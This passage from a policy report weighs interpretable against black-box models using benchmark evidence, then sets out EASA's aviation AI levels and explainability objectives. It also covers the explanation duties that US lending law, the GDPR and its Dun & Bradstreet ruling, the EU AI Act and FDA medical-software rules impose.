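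The least favourable evidence comes from *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark designed to get the best performance from every model. It uses 51 datasets selected from 1,053 candidates, tries up to 200 settings for most models and combines the best versions of each model.

| Model | Readable? | Elo rating | How much lower the best model's error was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | Yes | 919 | 30.6% |
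| EBM | Yes | 1292 | 14.4% |
| LightGBM | No | 1532 | 8.3% |
| RealMLP (neural network) | No | 1569 | 6.4% |

Elo ratings, borrowed from chess, reflect how often one model beats another. The 240-point gap means LightGBM should beat the EBM on about 80% of datasets, but the margins could be tiny. The last column is more useful to a regulator because it shows the size of the difference. An EBM with an AUC of 0.84 falls 0.16 short of a perfect score, and cutting that shortfall by 14.4% would raise the AUC to about 0.863.

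The gap between the EBM and the newest black boxes is wider. Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning*, which copied the benchmark's leaderboard in June 2026, lists the EBM at 1272 and TabPFN-3 at 1673. TabPFN-3 is a large network trained in advance to make predictions from new tables. A gap of that size implies that TabPFN-3 would beat the EBM on about 91% of datasets.

The interpretable models that come closest to black boxes in performance are not the easiest to read. On the same 24 real-world datasets, the compact models in *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* averaged between 0.898 and 0.900, about 0.01 below LightGBM. Simple models can do far worse on some datasets. *XNNTab* (2025) reports F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and penalise both missed cases and false alarms. Logistic regression scored 0.701 against 0.716 for boosted trees on one dataset,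 but 0.476 against 0.942 on another, where a decision tree scored 0.844. The evidence for Rudin's premise is therefore good for additive models on many tabular datasets, but much weaker for short rule lists.

Rudin expects accurate interpretable models to exist in many fields because limited data rarely single out one best model. Many different models may perform almost equally well, and the larger this group (she calls it the Rashomon set), the more likely it is to include a simple one. This is a plausible conjecture, but it may fail where outcomes depend on combinations of features. If two drugs are each harmless but dangerous together, an additive model that assigns no risk to either drug alone must assign none to the pair. Adding a term for the pair solves this, and that term can be shown in a graph, but nobody can draw a readable graph of a pattern involving five features.

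### Images, sensor signals and language

All these comparisons used tables whose columns had a clear meaning, such as age or debt. A runway detector receives millions of pixels, and no single pixel means "runway", so a curve for each pixel would explain nothing. Raw vibration signals from an engine have the same problem. No known rule list or additive model could replace a large language model on open-ended language tasks.

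Rudin accepts that interpretability is much harder to define for images, but thinks it can still be built into a model. Her example is a network that identifies birds by comparing parts of a picture with parts of its training pictures. It might match a bird's head and throat to those of a clay-coloured sparrow, then add up the similarities to reach its answer. She reports that such networks are about as accurate as the black boxes they were derived from. The matches are part of the calculation, so they are more faithful to it than a heat map produced afterwards. However, a neural network still computes the similarities, so an assessor can see that it matched two throats but not whether the plumage or the lighting caused the match.

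### What people can miss in a readable model

A model made entirely of readable parts can still be too big to follow, as the old expert systems often were. Rudin warns that older methods of building decision trees may use 200 conditions where five would be just as accurate. One remedy is to limit the model's size. *Predictability and stability testing to assess clinical decision instrument performance for children*, a study of rules for treating injured children, limited each rule to fewer than ten steps so that clinicians could apply it on the spot. Such a limit makes sense for a doctor in an emergency room, but a certifier who has months could work through a much longer model.

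Reading a model also doesn't reveal what its features are proxies for. If the second lender replaced its network with a scorecard that gave points for years at the current address, the rule would look harmless but could exclude most applicants from a district where people move often. To detect this, the assessor would have to compare refusal rates between districts, as for a black box.

A readable model does not always help the people who use it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) found in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* that people who could see the workings of a simple model were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes. Researchers at OVGU, the university in Magdeburg, warn that a model's mathematical interpretability does not make it explainable to its end users. This is evidence against readable models as a safeguard during use, but it is weaker evidence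 about certifiers, who have more time and are looking for faults in the model itself.

### Making the applicant justify a black box

Rudin's stricter proposal would ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. This would be hard to enforce, because nobody can prove that no such model exists, and "equally accurate" can be defined in many ways. Her weaker proposal would require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. An authority could build on this by requiring applicants to justify choosing a black box. Requiring this justification seems better than a ban, since it leaves room for black boxes on images and difficult tabular data without letting applicants assume that they need one.

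The main evidence would be a fair comparison between readable models and more complex ones. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends starting with simple models and measuring performance as complexity increases. The applicant should try several kinds of readable model, because *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) found no stable ranking among them for classification. For lending, *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning* lists candidates including explainable boosting machines and small decision trees optimised for accuracy.

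A fair comparison requires equal effort on both models. In tests by Erickson and colleagues, the EBM scored 1202 and LightGBM 1206 with default settings. Tuning and combining versions raised the EBM's score by 90 points and LightGBM's by 326. An applicant who tuned only the black box could therefore produce a large gap without faking any result. The authority should ask for a record of the settings tried for each model, and test the final models on data the applicant has never seen.

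The applicant should also state in advance how large a difference would matter. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* set this margin at 0.005 AUC and concluded that no competing model beat the EBM by more than that. A regulator would also need the difference in practical terms. If the black box would find 1,640 of 2,000 sick patients and the readable model 1,620, with the same number of false alarms, the regulator can weigh the 20 additional missed patients against the faults it might find by reading the model.

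If the black box performs better than the readable model, the applicant still has to show how they looked for misleading cues. The readable model can help with this even though nobody will deploy it, as the rule learner did in the pneumonia project.

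## How does the need for explanation depend on the human's role?

An applicant who has justified a black box and searched it for misleading cues must still decide what to tell the people who will work with it, which depends on what they can do. A pilot who is free to reject a system's advice needs grounds for rejecting it, but an aircraft without a pilot has nobody on board to use them. Aviation engineers and regulators have worked out these differences in unusual detail.

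### Full autonomy, handover and supervision

Delseny and colleagues distinguish three cases. If a system is fully autonomous, nobody intervenes while it runs, so explanations matter mainly after a failure. Engineers then have to find the cause and extent of the fault and show that their repair works. In 2021, the group considered the technology too immature for fully autonomous transport.

In the handover case, the system works alone but can pass control to a person. A monitor looks for situations that are far from the training data, or in which the model cannot tell the possible answers apart. When it finds one, the system transfers control to a simpler fail-safe program or to an operator. The operator must understand very quickly the situation, why they must take over, what problem the system could not solve and what they can do about it. Delseny and colleagues argue that the operator doesn't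 need the model's internal logic, which could do harm by slowing them down. For example, if a landing system can no longer detect the runway in haze 20 seconds before touchdown, the pilot needs a message such as "Runway not found: climb away or land by sight" rather than a heat map of the last image.

Under supervision, a person watches the system's decisions and overrides those they disagree with. The operator needs reasons, because an answer alone gives them little basis for disagreeing. The time available limits how much detail they can use. A doctor reviewing a diagnosis needs to know why the model preferred it to the alternatives. A driver supervising a car needs to see at once what the car has decided and which object on the road led to the decision. Delseny and colleagues suggest displaying the threats and the car's planned path over the driver's view of the road.

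Handover depends on the monitor detecting the problem. If the monitor detects 95 out of 100 dangerous situations, the other five look like normal operation to an operator who only receives takeover messages, so the operator has no reason to step in. A designer who relies on handover therefore needs evidence of how often the monitor misses a dangerous situation, or has to give the operator enough information to supervise the system as well.

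### EASA's six levels

In its 2024 concept paper, EASA classifies systems by how much authority the end user keeps. The end user is the person who works with the system in operation, such as a pilot, an air traffic controller or a maintenance engineer.

| Level | What the system does | End user's authority | Explanation the end user needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Gathers or analyses information | Full | None beyond existing practice |
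| 1B | Helps the user choose between options | Full | Enough to judge the advice |
| 2A | Carries out decisions that the user can check and override | Full | Feedback on what it decides and does |
| 2B | Shares goals and decisions with the user, and can reallocate tasks | Partial | Enough to discuss and negotiate |
| 3A | Decides and acts alone, but the user can step in after an alert | Limited | Enough to override it when necessary |
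| 3B | Decides and acts without a user | Not applicable | None, because there is no end user |

A display that highlights nearby aircraft is at level 1A. EASA expects it to change the pilot's work so little that the existing flight-deck design rules for preventing and managing crew errors are sufficient. A system that recommends a diversion airport is at level 1B, and the pilot needs to know why it chose that airport before deciding whether to go there. At level 2A, a system might configure the aircraft for landing. EASA warns that at level 2 designers must weigh the detail of an explanation against the attention it requires.

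For level 2B, EASA found no convincing example outside research, so it invented one called Proxima, a virtual co-pilot for an airliner with a single human pilot. In the scenario, the autopilot fails during the approach, so the pilot has to fly by hand. Proxima monitors the aircraft and the pilot, and can talk to the pilot or the controller and operate some of the aircraft's systems. Explanations at this level are part of a conversation about who should do what. At level 3A, one person on the ground might supervise several drones. The entries for level 3 were provisional, because the 2024 paper set objectives only for levels 1 and 2.

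The exemption at 1A is reasonable for a traffic display that pilots can check by looking out of the window, but less obviously so when users cannot check the information. One of EASA's examples is a neural network that predicts how fast aircraft climb and descend, to improve forecasts of their flight paths. Europe's air traffic network computes roughly 300 million such forecasts a day for about 30,000 flights, so nobody could read an explanation of each. The project instead specified automatic checks on the network's predictions and a fallback to another calculation method, which probably protect users better than explanations would.

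The entry for 3B is also too simple. In the Proxima example, EASA counts both the pilot and the air traffic controller as end users. If a pilotless aircraft left its planned route, a human controller would still want to know why, but could not ask a pilot.

### Three systems classified

Daedalean's visual landing system uses a camera to find the runway in clear daytime weather and shows the pilot how far the aircraft is from the correct approach path. EASA puts it at level 1A because it adds information without suggesting an action. The prototype nevertheless includes an explanation, an enlarged picture of the runway with the corners the system has detected. The system calculates its guidance from those corners, so a pilot who sees them in the right places has good reason to trust the guidance.

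If somebody connected the same network to an autopilot, EASA would expect the system to move to level 2 or higher, because the pilot would now be supervising a machine that flies the approach.

The level also does not indicate how dangerous a failure would be. According to EASA, the landing display could contribute to failures classed as "hazardous", the second most severe category. That severity normally requires level B software, which is above the limit EASA has initially set for machine learning.

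The second system monitors radio messages from air traffic control and suggests which frequency the pilot should tune to. It is at level 1B because the pilot makes a choice, even if only to accept or correct the suggestion. EASA identifies over-reliance as a risk. A pilot who has received 200 correct suggestions may accept the next one without thinking. Displaying the system's transcript of the message could help, since the pilot could compare it with what they remember.

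Boeing's experimental taxiing system is harder to classify. It receives the controller's instructions by radio, plans a route across the airfield and steers the aircraft once the crew have approved the route. The crew can override it at any time, but it repeats the instructions back to the controller without asking the crew first. According to the case description in EASA's paper, this leaves the crew with only partial authority, as at level 2B. The description still classifies the system as 2A because it resembles that level in every other respect.

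This is hard to reconcile with EASA's own rules, under which a system that fits several levels takes the highest and an applicant in doubt should assume the higher one. The choice matters because some objectives apply only at 2B. Applicants will also want to know how many automatic radio messages would count if one doesn't.

Once the level is clear, the applicant should determine, under objective EXP-10, what explanation the user needs for each output relevant to their tasks. For the taxiing system, the crew might need to see the spoken instructions the system received when they approve a route, but only the obstacle it detected when it brakes. Under Boeing's plan, the pilot sees the system's intentions, goals and constraints in real time, and maintenance staff get a more detailed log. Objectives EXP-11 to EXP-17 concern the quality of the explanations.

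### What developers and authorities need at every level

EASA treats explanations for developers, authorities, maintenance staff and investigators separately from those for end users. It expects to require the former at all levels, including 3B, with requirements that depend mainly on how severe a failure could be. An aircraft without a pilot might therefore need very thorough explanations in its certification file, even though it would need none in the cockpit.

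Under EXP-01, the applicant lists everyone other than end users who needs explanations, with their roles and expertise. Under EXP-02, the applicant states what each of them needs. At a minimum, the explanations should clarify how inputs lead to outputs, help detect remaining bias and support the claim that the model has no unintended behaviour. Under EXP-03, the applicant chooses methods that meet these needs. EASA gives two examples for networks that process images. Finding the inputs that most strongly activate parts of the network helps explain the model as a whole, while saliency maps explain single outputs. EASA expects these examples to change as research advances.

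The landing system's developers used saliency maps to check whether the network relied on features that other runways lack, such as unusual markings or nearby objects.

EASA also says that explainability "is impractical" without learning assurance, which is the planned work to show that the developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the model performs well enough on new inputs. If a network behaves erratically on new images, an explanation of one output is little help in predicting the next, so an applicant cannot offer heat maps in place of test results.

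Learning assurance in turn depends on explanations, because EXP-02 requires explanations that support it. A team can avoid circular reasoning by using heat maps to decide what to test next and then relying on the new test results.

EASA acknowledges that learning assurance may not make a complex model such as a neural network transparent enough. The applicant must then judge whether the remaining risk calls for an additional layer of protection. This partly answers DEEL's question about how far certification needs explainability. EASA seems willing to accept incomplete explainability if something else limits the harm, such as a conventional program that rejects implausible outputs. It does not specify how much protection a given degree of opacity requires.

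### Monitoring during operation

Objectives EXP-04 to EXP-08 are classed as explainability objectives, but they mostly concern monitoring. EXP-04 requires the system to indicate a level of confidence in the model's output. EXP-05 to EXP-07 require it to check that the inputs, outputs and confidence level stay within preset limits, and EXP-08 requires a record of those checks.

A confidence figure gives no reason for an output, so it explains very little under Delseny and colleagues' definition. It also doesn't show whether a separate explanation of the output is correct. But a warning that confidence has fallen too low is close to what an operator needs during a handover, when the model's reasons would only distract them.

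EXP-05 covers both the range of the inputs and their distribution, and either can go wrong without the other. Suppose a landing system misplaces the runway in 0.1% of clear images and 2% of hazy ones. If 2% of the test images were hazy, its overall error rate in testing would be about 0.14%. If an airline then uses it on routes where 40% of images are hazy, the error rate rises to 0.86%, about six times as high. Every image is still within the approved range, so a monitor that checks only the range will raise no alarm. Data from a single flight is too limited to reveal the change reliably, so somebody has to collect data from many flights.

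The remaining two objectives cover how the user responds to a warning. Under EXP-18, training and instructions must include procedures for responding to the monitors. Under EXP-19, users must learn of unsafe operating conditions in time to correct the problem. The landing system disables its guidance when an image is too unlike the training data or when its uncertainty is high. This is safe at level 1A because the pilot is already flying by sight in clear weather. If the system were controlling the aircraft through an autopilot, the same response could leave the pilot only seconds to take over.

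### Recording data for accident investigators

Under EXP-09, the applicant must provide a way to record and retrieve the data needed to explain the system's behaviour afterwards. EASA describes three uses for this data. The organisation operating the system uses it to monitor safety, and the applicant uses it to detect problems such as a gradual change in the inputs. Neither use requires a crash-protected recorder. The third use is official accident investigation, which aims to prevent further accidents and does not assign blame.

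For an investigation, the recording must let investigators reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs and identify any unexpected behaviour. It must also show when communication or cooperation between the user and the system deteriorated, which may require voice recordings or images of what the user did. On an aircraft, the memory must survive a crash and keep its data for a long time without power. Investigators also need the tools and documents to convert the data into a form they can understand.

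The inputs are particularly valuable when the system is a learned model. EASA's guidance covers only models that developers freeze before approval, so investigators could repeat the calculation by running the recorded images through an identical copy. They could not do this with a record of the outputs alone, which would show only what the system did. They could then alter the images, as researchers did with the tagged horse pictures, and see which change corrected the output. That would help them find the cause and predict where else the fault might appear.

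The landing system's network receives colour images of 512 by 512 pixels, each about 0.79 megabytes uncompressed. At ten images a second, storing these inputs for a ten-minute approach would take 4.7 gigabytes. EASA's example allows a system with limited storage to record only the outputs, or only situations in which other sensors disagree or uncertainty is high.

With that concession, no images would be recorded if the network confidently identified a road as a runway and no other sensor contradicted it, which is the case investigators would find hardest to explain. The concession is also hard to reconcile with the requirement to reconstruct the inputs. A better compromise would be to record every image but continuously overwrite the oldest, so that the last few minutes before an accident were always kept.

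### From guidance to rules in Europe

The 2024 concept paper is not binding, and EASA describes its objectives as an initial set. But the objectives already affect applicants, because EASA applies its concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are additional requirements for a particular project.

EASA published NPA 2025-07, a formal proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI, on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). EASA presents the proposal as aviation's response to the requirements of the European Union's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that it covers levels 1 and 2, which the 2024 paper also covered.

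The human's role remains central to the proposal. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA as saying that it classifies systems by their level of authority and uses safety impact as an additional criterion for adjusting the requirements. Explainability is one of the subjects the framework covers. The main change is legal, since the proposal would make guidance part of a regulatory framework for all aviation sectors. EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to connect this framework to each sector's existing rules.

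EASA (2026) has also released a proposed third issue of the concept paper, which was open for consultation for ten weeks until 12 August. The new issue extends the guidance to level 3, where the human may be remote or absent. It also adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and logic. This is the last concept paper planned under EASA's current roadmap. Waller, in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, places the third issue and the rulemaking in a consolidation phase from 2024 to 2027.

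A paper that EASA submitted to the International Civil Aviation Organization adds a level 0 below the others, for systems that gather and analyse information without interacting directly with an end user and without any link to decisions. Such systems hardly need to explain anything to a user, though developers and authorities may still need explanations.

### The United States and road vehicles

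The software levels that the FAA applies under DO-178C depend on how severe a failure would be. There is no separate scale for the human's role, although a crew's ability to cope with a failure affects its severity. Even so, according to EASA, a 2022 FAA report on Daedalean's landing system included flight tests and the analysis of saliency maps described above. The report covered one system and did not set out what the FAA would require of applicants.

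American and European standards bodies are jointly writing the draft standard ARP6983/ED-324, which could bring the two authorities' approaches closer together. EASA intends to draw on that work to complete its advice on how applicants can meet the objectives. If the FAA also accepts the finished standard, manufacturers could prepare much of their evidence once for both authorities.

The engineering organisation SAE publishes a separate scale of automation for road vehicles. Delseny and colleagues note that at level 3 the car may ask a human to intervene, which is the handover case. Their example of supervision is Tesla's advice that drivers keep their hands on the wheel while the autopilot is on. The road-vehicle standard ISO 21448 recommends checking whether a model's decisions rest on relevant data. Developers and assessors need this check more than drivers do.

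Explanations are in some ways harder to design for drivers than for pilots. An airline can train its pilots to respond to each warning, as EXP-18 requires, and test them regularly, but a carmaker cannot assume that a driver has read the manual. Its takeover message therefore has to work for someone who has never seen it before.

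## What do the laws on loans, automated decisions and medical software require?

Consumer and data-protection law may give rejected loan applicants the right to know why the lender turned them down, but this right is useful only if the explanation is accurate. Under US medical-device law, by contrast, a program that advises doctors may not need the regulator's approval if a doctor can check the basis for its advice.

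| Law | Who receives the explanation | What it must cover | Required quality | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Applicants refused credit or given worse terms | The principal reasons | Accurate about the factors the lender actually used | Regulators and courts |
| EU General Data Protection Regulation | People subject to fully automated decisions with serious effects | How their data led to the result | True to the procedure actually applied, and easy to understand | Data protection authorities and courts |
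| EU Consumer Credit Directive | Consumers whose credit assessment involves automated processing | The assessment, including its logic and risks | Clear and comprehensible | National authorities and courts |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | People harmed by decisions based on certain high-risk systems | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Clear and meaningful | National authorities |
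| US medical-device law (exemption) | Health professionals | The basis of each recommendation | Enough for independent review | The Food and Drug Administration |

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans lenders from discriminating on grounds such as race, sex and age. It also requires a lender that refuses credit or worsens its terms to give the applicant a statement of reasons, called an adverse action notice. Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) administers, sets out the details. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender must notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving a completed application. It can give its reasons then, or tell the applicant that they have 60 days to ask for them. The reasons must be specific, so a lender cannot simply say that the applicant's score was too low.

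The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons a lender gives to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored" and to include every principal reason. If an applicant passes the automated scoring but a loan officer then refuses the loan, the reasons must come from the officer's review, even if the score covered the same factors.

The second lender, whose network refused everyone from one district, would break this rule if it gave low income as its reason. It would have to name the applicant's area of residence, even if the applicant might not see what that has to do with repaying a loan.

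The rule is much stricter about accuracy than about detail. A lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, "length of residence" is a sufficient reason, although it doesn't tell the applicant whether they had lived at their address for too short a time or how much longer would be enough. According to the commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

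Lenders can choose how to select the reasons. One accepted method compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, and another compares them with the average for all applicants. The results can differ, as the first lender's scorecard shows with some invented averages:

| | Income | Debt | Missed payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant | 28 | −12 | −20 |
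| Average of those who just passed | 30 | −14 | −5 |
| Average of all applicants | 52 | −15 | −3 |

The applicant scores 15 points lower on missed payments and 2 points lower on income than people who barely passed. Compared with all applicants, they score 17 points lower on missed payments and 24 points lower on income, so the top reason depends on the comparison group. This hardly matters with three factors, because the notice can list both reasons, but in a model with 40 factors the choice of method could determine which four the applicant sees.

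Unlike a scorecard, a neural network has no points to compare, so the lender needs a post hoc method to produce them. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) argue in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that the law requires notices to be faithful to the model, but show that different tests of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

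Nobody approves these notices in advance. Several federal regulators and the state attorneys general can enforce the duty, and some of the laws involved allow private lawsuits. But an applicant who sees only the notice is unlikely to realize if it is false.

### The withdrawn guidance and the 2026 rule

The CFPB applied these duties to machine learning in two circulars. In 2022, it stated that lenders who use complex algorithms still owe specific reasons, even if they don't understand their own models well enough to give them. Under *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), a lender may not tick the closest reason on the checklist in the CFPB's sample forms if it isn't the real one. If an algorithm refuses an applicant because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be acceptable. If a lender cuts a customer's credit limit because of where they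 shop, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the lender might have to name the type of shop or goods.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. They were among 67 documents the agency withdrew that day, and the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* says the withdrawals are not necessarily final. The National Consumer Law Center's *Federal Agency Interpretation* notes that the agency did not dispute the documents' content or conclusions.

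The duty still applies after the withdrawal, because the circulars were statements of policy that imposed no legal requirements. The ban on ticking the closest reason comes from the commentary to Regulation B. But lenders lost worked examples of how the rule applies to algorithms and a public indication of how the CFPB intended to enforce it.

In April 2026, the CFPB published the biggest change to Regulation B in decades. The rule took effect on 21 July, according to *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO). The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) lists disparate impact, the discouragement of applicants, and special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups as the rule's subjects, but does not list the duty to give reasons.

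Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that the rule effectively eliminates disparate-impact liability under the Act. Under this legal theory, a lender can be liable for a neutral-looking policy that falls much more heavily on a protected group, even if the lender did not intend to discriminate. Critics of explanation requirements often suggest that authorities should compare outcomes between groups instead. In lending, such a comparison is now a weaker basis for a claim under this Act, which makes a notice that accurately states the factors a model used more valuable.

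### The dispute over a right to explanation in Europe

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers automated decisions of every kind. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, the law authorises or the person has agreed to. Where the exception is a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

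The word "explanation" appears only in recital 71, part of the introductory text, which helps courts interpret the law but is not binding by itself. *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, 2017) concluded that people had no legally binding right to the reasons for a particular decision. Legislators had left explanations out of the safeguards in Article 22, and the paper interpreted Article 15 as covering only how a system works in general. On this reading, the first lender would have to disclose that it considers income, debt and missed payments, but not why it rejected a particular applicant.

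Selbst and Powles (2017) disagreed in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*. They argued that the information must be meaningful to the person who receives it, and must at least let them exercise their other rights, such as contesting the decision. They also doubted that general and specific explanations are easy to separate. Their doubt is clearly justified for the scorecard, because an applicant who knows the rule and their own data can calculate the score. It is less convincing for a neural network, because no general description short enough to read would let an applicant work out their own result.

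### The Court of Justice's ruling on credit scores

The dispute remained largely academic until a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Austria's data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment to the customer, whom the court papers call CK. The company objected that it was protecting a trade secret. It lost in court in 2019, but the city of Vienna declined to enforce the judgment, saying the company had already told CK enough.

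The company had given CK a score that indicated very good credit standing, but the operator had refused her because the assessment found her not creditworthy, so what the company had told her seemed to be false. An Austrian court asked an expert what she would need to check the explanation. The expert listed the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her on each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. The expert also wanted the company to provide scores calculated under the same rule during the six months before and after hers.

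The Court of Justice of the European Union settled the main question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), holding that Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to an explanation of both how the decision-making mechanism works and the result it produced for them. The court reasoned that people cannot effectively contest a decision unless they understand the reasons for it. The company must explain in plain language the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the person understands which of their data it used. A complex formula or a description of every step is not enough, and the complexity of a model does not excuse the company from this duty.

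The judges suggested that, for profiling of this kind, a court might accept a statement of how far different data would have changed the result. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) had proposed such statements, called counterfactual explanations, as a way to give people useful reasons without disclosing a model's internal logic. The ruling does not specify which counterfactual to report when several are true. For the first lender's applicant, the one about income would be more useful than the one about missed payments, because the applicant may be able to change their income but not their payment history.

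The words "actually applied" legally require the explanation to be accurate. If the Austrian court found that the real assessment differed from the one disclosed to CK, the company would have to explain how it had obtained the real result. The judges did not adopt the expert's list, however, so people have a right to a true explanation but may not receive the information they need to verify it.

An authority or court is in a better position to check an explanation. A company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see. The judges also ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. Giving the information to an authority or court could allow somebody independent to compare the explanation with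 the model, as a certifier might. However, the stated purpose of this procedure is to balance competing rights, and an authority would still need technical expertise to judge whether an explanation is faithful.

The right is also limited in scope, because Article 22 concerns decisions based *solely* on automated processing. In its 2023 judgment on the German credit agency SCHUFA, the same court held that producing a score can itself count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. A lender whose staff actually weigh the score against other evidence may still fall outside the article.

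### Newer European duties

The Consumer Credit Directive (Directive 2023/2225) closes part of this gap. It applies whenever a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data, even if an employee makes the final decision. The consumer can ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. They can also give their point of view and request a review. Member states had to apply their national versions from 20 November 2026, so there has been little time to see how lenders comply.

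The AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including two that help a bank's staff rather than its customers. Article 13 requires providers to design these systems so that the organisations using them can interpret the outputs. Article 14 requires effective human oversight, so the people overseeing a system must be able to interpret its outputs correctly, avoid relying on them too much, and override them.

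Article 86 lets people ask for an explanation of a decision that has a significant adverse effect on them and is based on the output of certain high-risk systems. The organisation that made the decision must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right covers decisions that people make with a system's help. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* confirms that the Act's list of high-risk uses, Annex III, includes assessing people's creditworthiness, except to detect fraud.

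Most of these rules do not apply yet. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that an amending law postponed the rules for high-risk uses in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The rules for AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation now apply from 2 August 2028.

It is less clear when Article 86 takes effect. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes the delay as covering sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which include Articles 13 and 14. Article 86 is in a later chapter, so it seems to have kept its original date of 2 August 2026. But Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, is in one of the delayed sections. A bank could therefore tell an applicant who relied on Article 86 today that none of its systems is legally high-risk yet.

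### Why the person affected should receive reasons

These laws rest on the idea that people who lose out from a decision deserve to know why. Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, defends it by appeal to informed self-advocacy, the ability to look after one's interests when dealing with a powerful institution. People need to know an institution's rules in advance so they can plan around them. After a decision, they need to know how the rules led to it so they can challenge mistakes and hold the institution to account. Vredenburgh argues that people's interest in informed self-advocacy is strong enough to create a moral right to explanations when the stakes are high.

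The first lender's scorecard shows how much the content of an explanation matters to someone who wants to contest a decision. Suppose one of the applicant's two missed payments belongs to a stranger with the same name. If the notice gives "missed payments" as the reason, the applicant knows which record to check and can have the entry removed. The score then rises from −4 to 6, which is still below the pass mark of ten. The applicant would have learned from a good counterfactual that removing one entry was not enough, and that they also needed 4,000 euros more income or 4,000 euros less debt.

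Vredenburgh's right to explanation is broader than the legal rights, because it includes explanations of why an institution's rules are justified. Under Regulation B, a lender doesn't have to say why a factor counted against the applicant. The Court of Justice requires a company to describe the principles it applied but doesn't require it to justify them in the explanation.

A sceptic could accept that people have this interest but doubt that individual explanations protect it well. A single applicant, unlike an auditor with all the records, cannot see that a lender is refusing everyone from one district, and many people lack the time or knowledge to challenge a bank. Explanations can also help people game a model. If a lender favours applicants with few bank accounts, some applicants will close accounts without becoming more likely to repay.

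This is a good argument for audits and for not relying on refused applicants to police lenders, but it doesn't show that audits can replace individual reasons. One wrong assessment among thousands would hardly change any group's refusal rate, so comparing those rates would not have helped CK. The case for giving reasons is strongest when the person knows something the institution doesn't, for example that a missed payment was somebody else's.

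### Options for bank supervisors

Bank supervisors are concerned instead with whether a bank understands its models well enough to control the risk of large losses. *Managing Explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025) is a paper from the Financial Stability Institute, which supports financial supervisors around the world. It finds that existing rules on model risk rarely mention explainability but often assume it, because a bank can hardly document, validate and independently review a model that nobody can explain. The paper also warns that explanation methods can be inaccurate and unstable.

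Supervisors could let banks use a complex model that is hard to explain if it performs better and the bank adds safeguards, such as closer monitoring and human oversight. The authors suggest stricter limits on models that determine how much capital a bank must hold against losses. A supervisor could allow complex models only for certain types of risk, or set an output floor. For example, if the standard formula requires €100 million of capital and the floor is 75%, the bank must hold at least €75 million even if its model calculates that €50 million is enough. The floor limits the harm from a faulty model without requiring anyone to explain the model, much like the extra layer of protection that EASA considers for aircraft. The authors also want supervisors to train their staff to assess these models.

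US banking regulators have chosen a light approach. The *Model Risk Management* bulletin (2026) of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) announced that three banking agencies had replaced their 2011 guidance. The new guidance covers testing, validation and monitoring, including whether a model is conceptually sound, but excludes generative AI and AI agents. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They plan to ask for information on how banks use AI. For now, US loan applicants have a stronger legal right to the reasons for a model's decision than this guidance gives bank examiners.

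### Medical software that a doctor can check

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if it diagnoses or treats disease. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts software that supports clinical decisions if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals, it must work with medical information, and it must support a health professional's decisions. The maker must also intend the software to let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

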